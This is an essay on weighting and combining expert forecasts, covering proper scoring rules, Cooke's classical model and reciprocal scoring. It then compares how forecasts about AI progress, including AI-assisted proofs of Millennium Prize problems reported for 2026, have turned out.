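Even a well-chosen panel contains good and bad judges, and an ordinary average counts them equally. Organizers could give the better judges more influence, but titles, publications and colleagues' ratings are poor ways to identify them, as the tests on biologists and economists showed. Organizers can instead ask everyone some questions whose answers they can check, and use the results to decide how much each person's other answers should count.

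### Why an honest answer gets the best score

A score is useful only if people can't improve it by misreporting what they think. Suppose an expert believes there is a 30% chance that a new model will pass some test. If she says 30%, her expected Brier score is:

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

If she says 90% to get attention, it is:

0.3 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.003 + 0.567 = 0.57

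Lower scores are better, so exaggerating costs her 0.36 on average. For any belief *q* and any stated probability *p*:

expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

She can't change the first term, which depends only on how uncertain she is. The second term is zero only if she states her true belief. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a better score by misreporting her probability. If organizers penalized forecasts by the plain difference between the probability and the outcome, without squaring it, a forecaster who believed an event had a 30% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 by saying 30% and only 0.30 by saying 0%. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, report that the rule used by Good Judgment Open was not proper. They also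 found that Metaculus tournaments, which paid only the top few forecasters, encouraged people to distort their probabilities and withhold useful information.

The Brier score also gives experts little incentive to be careful with very small probabilities. Someone who believes a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance but carelessly says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, yet this worsens their expected score by less than 0.0001. The incentive is just as weak for questions about human extinction, where a tenfold error matters a great deal.

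### How Cooke's classical model works

In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the *classical model*, the best-known method of weighting experts by their record. People have used it to study volcanoes, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets. Experts answer the questions the organizers care about, along with test questions from the same field whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn.

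For each quantity, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. These values divide the possibilities into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore expect about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to fall in the four ranges. Here are two imaginary experts:

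| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Anna is overconfident, since eight of the 20 answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only two. To measure how far she is from the expected pattern, organizers compare the share of answers in each range, *s*, with the share that should be there, *p*, and add up the results for the four ranges:

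relative entropy = sum of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

This is zero if the shares match perfectly, and it grows as they move apart. For Anna it is:

2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.45) ≈ 0.311

The organizers multiply this by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of test questions, which gives 40 × 0.311 ≈ 12.4. They then use the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the *calibration score*, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a figure at least this large by chance. Anna's score is about 0.006. Ben's relative entropy is only 0.0056, which gives a figure of 0.22 and a calibration score of about 0.97.

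Ben's score of 0.97 means that 97% of perfectly calibrated experts would have deviated from the expected pattern at least as much as he did, not that he was right 97% of the time.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, examined 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015. Of the 320 experts, all established in their fields, only 87 scored above 0.05 for calibration, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Colson and Cooke also report that weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them can give badly calibrated results.

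Small differences in calibration scores don't mean much. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that with ten test questions, the most common number, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require a fractional number of answers in each range. They also describe two experts who gave identical 5% and 95% values on ten questions. One gave a middle value that was exactly right four times but scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83. The exact hits all counted as falling in the lower-middle range, which left too many answers there. Hanea and Nane advise treating the scores as rough levels.

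Calibration alone would reward people for being vague, so the model also calculates an *information score*. It compares the four probabilities with the share of the whole plausible range, *r*, that each of the expert's ranges takes up:

information = sum of *p* × ln(*p* / *r*)

Suppose a percentage could be anything from 0 to 100. An expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. An expert who gives 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, despite the wide range, because she puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

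Each expert's weight is then proportional to:

calibration score × average information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off

If Anna's average information score is 2 and Ben's is 1, the products of their calibration and information scores are 0.012 and 0.97, so Anna gets about 1% of the weight even though her ranges are much narrower. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, but calibration scores can differ by a factor of many thousands. An expert therefore can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. The organizers usually choose the cut-off that gives the weighted panel the best score. In the long run, the cut-off also makes the weights a proper scoring rule.

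Clemen (2008) asked whether experts have a reason to be honest on each separate question, rather than over a long series. Suppose an expert's ranges are too wide, so that all 20 true answers fall inside them, ten on each side of her middle values. Her calibration score would be 0.24. If she deliberately spoiled two answers, one too high and one too low, she would have the perfect pattern and score 1. Honestly narrowing her ranges would serve her better, because it would also raise her information score, but a deliberate miss affects the calibration score in the same way as an honest one.

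The weights can be extreme, as they were in a study of the damage done by invasive species in the Great Lakes. Before the official figures came out, nine experts answered 13 test questions, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed in 2006. According to Colson and Cooke, the best calibration score was 0.45 and the worst was about two in a billion. Two experts received 65% and 35% of the weight, and the other seven received none. The weighted panel scored 0.93 for calibration, compared with 0.04 for an equally weighted panel. The two panels' middle estimates of the damage were similar, but the equally weighted panel's ranges were 34% wider on average.

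### Whether the weights improve new answers

The Great Lakes comparison favors the weighted panel, because the organizers scored it on the same 13 questions they had used to set the weights. A fair test needs new questions. Clemen (2008) raised this issue in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, and Cooke (2008) called it the critique's most important. Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights without it, and scored the weighted panel on the missing question. The weighted panel beat the equally weighted one in nine of 14 studies. By chance alone, it would win nine or more about a fifth of the time.

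Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. In his example, one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. If it has landed heads and tails equally often, they deserve equal weight, and their average is a correct 50%. But if we remove one of the tails, the remaining tosses favor the first expert, who gets four times the weight of the second. Their weighted average then gives the missing tail a chance of only 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite mistake. The example uses simpler weights than the classical model's, but the objection seems sound.

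A better test uses most of the questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for the same 33 studies, trying every way of using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Weighting experts by their record beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33. But its combined score, calibration times information, was on average only 1.44 times that of equal weighting, compared with 3.36 times when the same questions were used to set the weights and check them. Clemen was therefore right that much of the apparent advantage doesn't carry over to new questions, though some does.

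Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies, and weighting experts by their record beat weighting them equally in 42. But on new questions the record-weighted panels were less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for the equally weighted ones. They won because their ranges were narrower and so more informative. A government that mainly wants to avoid nasty surprises might reasonably prefer the equally weighted panel, whose wider ranges are a little more reliable.

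There is stronger evidence that some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of the real experts' answers. If the differences between experts were only luck, two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. In perhaps a fifth of the panels, the differences could still have been luck.

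Knowing that experts differ in skill doesn't tell us how much weight to give each one. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using only 13 of the questions at a time, and repeated this for all 560 possible sets of 13. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these trials, and seven of those eight had all of the weight in some trials and none in others, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke also co-wrote the tests on 33 and 49 studies that favored his own method. Colson and Cooke mention Lin and Cheng's analysis of 40 older studies, which found no significant advantage for weighting, but they dispute its calculations. Weighting by record is probably worth the effort if there are plenty of good test questions; otherwise, equal weighting is a reasonable choice.

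### Three ways to combine five probabilities

Organizers also have to choose a formula for combining the answers, and the choice can matter as much as the weights. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The mean is 15.6% and the median is 5%.

A third method averages the *log odds*. It converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), averages the logarithms of those odds, and converts the result back to a probability. Here the average is −2.64, which gives odds of 0.071 and a probability of 6.6%.

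The three methods respond very differently when one person changes an answer:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 15.6% | 5% | 6.6% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 23.4% | 5% | 14.1% |
| The lowest becomes 0.01% | 15.4% | 5% | 2.7% |

Neither change affects the median, which limits the influence of careless or attention-seeking answers but also of a lone expert who knows something. The mean barely changes when someone moves from 1% to 0.01%, although that person now thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller. Averaging log odds gives more weight to extreme answers at both ends, and a single answer of 0% would make the combined probability zero.

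If all five experts see the same new evidence and double their odds, averaging log odds doubles the combined odds too, which is an advantage over the mean, where they rise by only about half. But the mean makes more sense if we think that one of the five understands the problem and we don't know which. In that case there is a one-in-five chance that 60% is right, and a combined figure of 6.6% would be too low.

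We know of no record of AI catastrophes that could show which method works best, so a careful report would print the individual answers. Weighting the answers would add to the uncertainty, because the mean depends on the weights chosen. The mean would be about 32% if the expert who said 60% had half of the weight and the others shared the rest equally, but 4.5% if that expert had no weight.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can misrepresent their views. Suppose one expert is 90% sure AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is 90% sure it will arrive between 2070 and 2090. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2049 to 2061, a period in which neither expects it. Averaging their probabilities year by year puts about half of the probability in each expert's range, which correctly represents their disagreement. Averaging the ends of ranges gave calibration scores below 0.05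 in 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined.

Some of the benefit credited to weighting comes from the formula used to combine experts' answers. Cooke and colleagues found that the average of experts' medians missed the truth by about 1.58 times as much as the median of a weighted panel, and by 1.29 times as much as the median of an equally weighted panel that combined whole distributions. Organizers could therefore get a good part of the improvement by combining whole distributions, without asking any test questions.

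### Finding test questions about AI

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the questions that matter. Hanea and Nane say the best test questions ask for predictions in the same subject, with answers that become known soon after the experts have finished. Questions about the past or a neighboring subject work less well. General-knowledge questions are no use, because experts do no better than other people on questions such as the population of Venice, and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their own field.

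Good test questions are easy to write for forecasts of AI's abilities next year. Organizers could ask for the best score on a programming benchmark in three months, or the price of running a certain model. Test questions for the long-run risks are much harder to find. Someone could predict benchmark scores very well by extending the lines on a chart and still have no idea whether people will be able to control a system far more capable than themselves. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes."

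Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another, and recommend putting test questions in the same form as the real ones. This is difficult for questions about extinction, because extinction is a yes-or-no event and the classical model works almost entirely with quantities. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but it needs many more test questions and people have rarely used it.

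Tests on related questions can still rule people out. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on measurable hacking exercises as necessary, but not sufficient, for an estimator of cyber risk to be reliable. Their panels of language models passed this test, but differed most from human panels on forecasts for the distant future and on open-ended counts. Similarly, if a famous researcher's ranges for next year's models are usually wrong, we should trust his ranges for 2050 less. A good record on next year's models is much weaker evidence for his 2050 ranges than a bad record is against them.

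AI benchmarks also go out of date quickly. A question about a hard benchmark separates good forecasters from bad ones while models score 20% and nobody knows how fast they will improve, but not once they score 98% and everyone can predict the next result. Scores can rise that much within a year or two, so organizers have to keep writing new questions. Old records also lose value, because someone who was well calibrated when progress was slow may have assumed that it would stay slow.

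The calibration score also assumes that the questions are independent, but benchmark results tend to rise together. Suppose one surprising new model puts six of the 20 true answers above an expert's 95% values, giving a pattern of 1, 6, 7 and 6. Her calibration score would be about 0.004, worse than Anna's, although her only real mistake was failing to foresee that model. Organizers can reduce the problem by spreading the questions over different subjects and dates.

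Scoring experts takes time. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions and a workshop of at least a day. A survey as short as ESPAI could hardly score everyone properly, but a panel that meets repeatedly, such as LEAP, has a much better chance of building useful records.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check in time

A proper scoring rule can't motivate anyone if the score arrives too late. At 5% interest, a prize of $100 paid in 2050 is worth about $31 in 2026, and many of the experts will have retired by then. Forecasts of human extinction could be scored only if people survived, so an expert's best strategy would be to say 0%, whatever they believed.

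*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying people to predict one another's answers instead. Organizers split forecasters with good records into two groups and reward each person for getting close to the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth. LEAP's question about how its own panel would vote in 2030 used a similar idea.

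To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten things for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that prizes would go to those closest to the truth, and another that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group got random prizes. Errors were scaled so that the third group's average was zero and lower was better. The typical score was −0.53 for those aiming at the truth, −0.52 for those aiming at the superforecasters and −0.34 for those with random prizes. On a second measure, which used people's whole ranges, those aiming at the truth did better by a small but statistically significant amount.

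This is good evidence that predicting a trusted panel's forecasts can make people as careful as predicting the truth. But the forecasts covered less than four weeks, on subjects where superforecasters had a strong record. Nobody has a record of forecasting what AI will do over several decades, so it isn't clear whom the participants should trust.

The method could reward conformity. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many will die in pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They can win with a careful estimate of 500 million, a figure of 100 million from a quick search, or a zero given without any effort. Karger and colleagues show that participants will give the careful answer if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the work, and believes that anyone who does it will reach the same answer. The second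 condition is implausible for AI, where well-informed people still disagree after years of study.

In their mathematical model, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize, so her best answer is a weighted average:

answer = (*a* × own belief + *b* × expected answer of the others) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is how much she cares about the truth and *b* is how much she cares about the prize. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% but expects the others to say 5%. If she cares equally about both, she will say 17.5%. If she cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will say 10%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased, which gives her no reason to expect the others to differ from her. AI researchers do have a reason to expect differences, because they know roughly who in the field is worried and who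 isn't.

People also have a reason to ignore anything that only they know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this doesn't help with company secrets. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model knows that the other team hasn't, so she would lose money by letting it change her forecast, even though her knowledge might be the most valuable on the panel.

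The paper also covers the risks that forecasters will be lazy and that friends on opposite teams will coordinate their answers. It suggests keeping the teams anonymous and having outside judges grade forecasters' written reasons. These precautions are sensible, but they don't help an honest, hardworking forecaster who thinks everyone else is wrong.

Organizers could ask for both the forecaster's own probability and her prediction of the other group's median, and pay only for the second. The forecaster in the example could then report 30% and 5%. She would have no financial reason to think hard about the 30%, but she wouldn't have to hide it to win the prize.

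## How forecasts about AI have turned out so far

By December 2026, enough AI forecasts had reached their target dates to compare some forecasting methods by their results. Most of these forecasts were about test scores only a few years ahead, so they are better evidence of who can predict next year's models than of who is right about AGI. Careful panels have mostly underestimated progress, and some people with an obvious stake in fast progress have been more accurate.

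### The tournament of 2022

The XPT has had the most time to produce results. Between June and October 2022, it brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

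| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

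The chance of all four results happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. Taken at face value, the superforecasters' estimates therefore put that chance at 2.3% at most, and the experts' estimates put it at 8.6% at most. If the results were unrelated, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000, but the results are clearly related, because a better model tends to do better on every test.

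Over all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters made up for their errors on AI partly by doing better on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

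The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. So the experts may have done better on AI just because they were more optimistic about technology, not because they understood AI better.

Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have done very badly on AI benchmarks. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

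The tournament's organizers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Participants with high and low estimates of the risk from AI had similar records, so a reader can't use those records to choose between them. The analysis could have missed a weak relationship because it covered only 38 questions, few of them about AI.

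Forecasts in other contests were also too low. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and they underestimated progress. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters underestimated it again, and experts underestimated it even more. In the XPT, though, experts were closer than superforecasters. So the evidence that both groups tend to underestimate AI progress is stronger than the evidence that either group is reliably more accurate.

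### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 had what looks like a terrible sample. Its organizers recruited 421 people mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Most of those who worked in AI had done so for five years or less. But as Epoch AI found, their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were often good:

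| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
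| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of this accuracy was luck. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model were about 30% too low, and those made afterward were about 10% too high. The overall median was almost exactly right because it combined both groups.

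Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. For the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the answer an average of 81% of the time, which is excellent calibration. For revenue, they did so only 58% of the time. The starting figure in the survey was out of date, but that doesn't explain the whole error. Tripling revenue was at the high end of the growth respondents expected, and would have taken it from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion, but it actually grew nearly fivefold.

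Respondents did worse on questions about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that a model could give people with only basic training real help in making such weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

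Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no better at forecasting the benchmarks than those who expected it later. As in the XPT, people with very different long-run views were about equally accurate in the short run. This may be because two people can both expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but only one concludes that HLMI is near, while the other thinks benchmarks have little to do with most jobs.

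### LEAP forecasts that models soon overtook

LEAP's experts are much more prominent than the AI Digest's respondents, and its organizers chose them much more carefully. But the AI Digest's respondents came closer on the one benchmark that both groups forecast for the same date. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert, asked in mid-2025, predicted a best score of 31% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, while the public predicted 27%. The actual best score was about 41%, ten points above the experts' median. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% months earlier.

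The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 41.3%, so the outcome was high, but well within what the experts thought possible. Their median forecast of 75% for the end of 2030 now looks like a larger mistake, because by the fall of 2026 AI systems had solved open research problems far harder than the exercises in the part of the benchmark that LEAP asked about.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey in which panelists predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030 almost five years early.

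But that score came from only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. If we treat the 15 as a random sample of similar problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by at least one model by only two. A lucky score still counts, since the question was about the best result anyone achieved, but it is weaker evidence of a leap in ability than the headline percentages suggest.

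The panel's forecast of METR's *time horizon* also looks likely to be wrong. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the best figure rose 84% as much as the median expert expected it to rise by December.

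The median expert also predicted that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. One panelist estimated that time horizons grow between fourfold and tenfold a year, and Murphy and colleagues think the true rate is probably in that range, though they stress the uncertainty. Growing fourfold a year, a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts must therefore have expected growth to slow a great deal, which may still happen.

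### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous mathematical problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert in LEAP gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution, produced by an internal AI system, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are spread out. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved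 math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that the steps were valid.

Despite these proofs, a panelist who said 10% for 2027 may well get an excellent score. LEAP's question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute reporting that someone has found a solution. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it counts a problem as solved. For proofs released in the fall of 2026, the earliest date is late 2028. The question for 2027 will therefore probably resolve as "no", giving that panelist a Brier score of 0.01, even though AI has already helped to solve two of the problems. If the Clay institute takes seven years, as it did with the one problem solved earlier,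 the question for 2030 will also resolve as "no".

Some panelists knew about this rule and lowered their numbers because of it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave only 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Others may have overlooked the rule and forecast only when AI would find a proof. The median of 20% for 2030 mixes these forecasts with ones that also allowed for the paperwork, so it doesn't show how far the panel underestimated AI.

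Williams reports that, after the Navier–Stokes proof, LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was proved within that time.

Even this doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it can change how much we trust one forecaster compared with another. As with the costly actions of company leaders, we multiply the odds favoring one forecaster over the other by the ratio of the probabilities they gave the event.

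Suppose we think the panel is three times as likely as a rival to have the right model of AI progress. The panel gives an event a 10% chance, and the rival gives it 40%. If the event happens, the odds in the panel's favor become 3 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.75, so our confidence in the panel falls from 75% to 43%. We would then trust the rival more, but with plenty of room for doubt. If the event doesn't happen, an outcome the panel gave 90% and the rival 60%, the odds become 3 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 4.5, and our confidence in the panel rises to 82%.

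A run of surprises in the same direction is stronger evidence. Half of all outcomes should fall above a well-calibrated panel's medians, but in the XPT and LEAP nearly all the notable AI results have been higher than the panels expected. The benchmarks are related, so these results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, but the pattern is still hard to explain as bad luck alone.

### Ten public statements judged by one rule

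A fair comparison of interviews and public statements, like one of panels, should include both people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress, and judge them by the same rule. In the table below, five statements predict fast progress and five predict slow progress. A statement counts as wrong if the event didn't happen by the last date the speaker gave, or happened when the speaker had said it wouldn't. It counts as open if that date has not yet passed.

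| Speaker and date | Claim | Can anyone check it? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Partly, since "better" could mean at reading scans or at the whole job | Wrong about the job |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI will probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Partly | Wrong |
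| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | By 2026 or 2027, AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things | Partly | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | His team is close to solving a Millennium problem, and will do so within 18 months | Yes | Wrong, but a rival's AI solved one about two months after the deadline |
| Tyler Cowen, 2025 | AI will match top human forecasters in one to two years | Yes, with an agreed test | Probably right, but disputed |
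| Yann LeCun, 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Yes | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | AGI will not arrive in 2025 | Partly | Right by most definitions |
| President of the Clay Mathematics Institute, June 2025 | AI is very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems | Partly, since "very far" has no date | Wrong |
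| Nate Silver, 2025 | AI will need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters | Yes, with an agreed test | Probably wrong, but disputed |
| Terence Tao, shortly before the proof | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | Yes | Wrong by 24 years |

Hinton's forecast about radiology is probably the most famous failed prediction in AI. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, but hospitals were still training and hiring them ten years later. He has since said that he spoke too broadly, that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. If an interviewer had asked him at the time of the talk what it meant for AI to do "better" than radiologists, his prediction would have been easier to judge.

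Musk and Marcus made opposing forecasts for 2025, and Marcus was right. At the end of that year, the best models still failed most of the problems on FrontierMath, and experts could beat them at many tasks. Musk had hedged his forecast, calling the outcome only "increasingly likely". But he gave a probability of about 100% that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. That is his only statement that could be scored directly with a scoring rule, provided people could agree on how to measure the outcome.

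In March 2025, Amodei's company told the US government that by 2027 AI systems would match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports the part about mathematics, but not yet the part about most disciplines. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a prediction that will remain open until 2030. His prediction that AI would write 90% of American code within six months went badly, and one LEAP panelist called it "a fantastic dud".

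The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a disagreement between Silver and Cowen about when AI would match superforecasters. Who was right depends on the test. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, which would make Cowen right and Silver wrong by about a decade. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company has not found AI equal to superforecasters in its own work for clients, though it admits that its sample is small. It also points out that professional forecasters still beat the models "by a large margin" in contests run by the forecasting website Metaculus. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial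 reason to want this to be true, but the contests are real evidence.

The people who predicted slow progress did worse than the others in this table, but ten statements can't show which side is generally more accurate, because a different ten could give a different tally. The table also has the selection bias it is meant to study. People remember Hinton's remark about radiologists because it was so wrong. Almost none of the ten speakers gave a probability, which a Brier score requires. A panelist who writes down 31% takes a greater risk of looking foolish than someone who says "very far away."

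### AGI forecasts that nobody can score yet

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. These forecasts are still unresolved, and the surprises described so far don't settle whether the dates are too late.

Readers often drop that assumption, which makes AGI sound closer than the panel thinks it is. To get the overall chance of AGI by a given year, we can multiply the chance that it comes this century by the chance that it comes by that year if it does:

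- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough, because the medians come from different questions and may not match any one expert's views. Even so, a newspaper that reports "experts expect AGI by 2050" gives a date several years earlier than the panel's answers imply.

The survey closed before the proofs of fall 2026, so panelists may give earlier dates when the institute next asks them, though the proofs don't necessarily justify doing so. Williams points out that the kind of intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. LEAP's definition of AGI covers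 every mainly non-physical occupation, and many of these rely more on that kind of planning than on mathematics.

An XPT question will provide an early test. In 2022, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts put it at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he does affirm it, the result will favor the experts by nine to one; otherwise it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups expected him not to.

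### When interested parties came closer

Hassabis's claim about the Millennium problems is the case hardest to reconcile with trusting panels over executives. He was talking about a secret project at the AI company he runs, so listeners had good reason to be suspicious. One LEAP panelist thought a solution was far off "notwithstanding bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests." Mayland also wondered whether Hassabis was exaggerating, but he took the claim seriously. It influenced his forecast more than anything else did, and his forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median. The Navier–Stokes proof came 20 months after Hassabis spoke. Mayland was right to listen to him, although Hassabis was wrong about which company would succeed.

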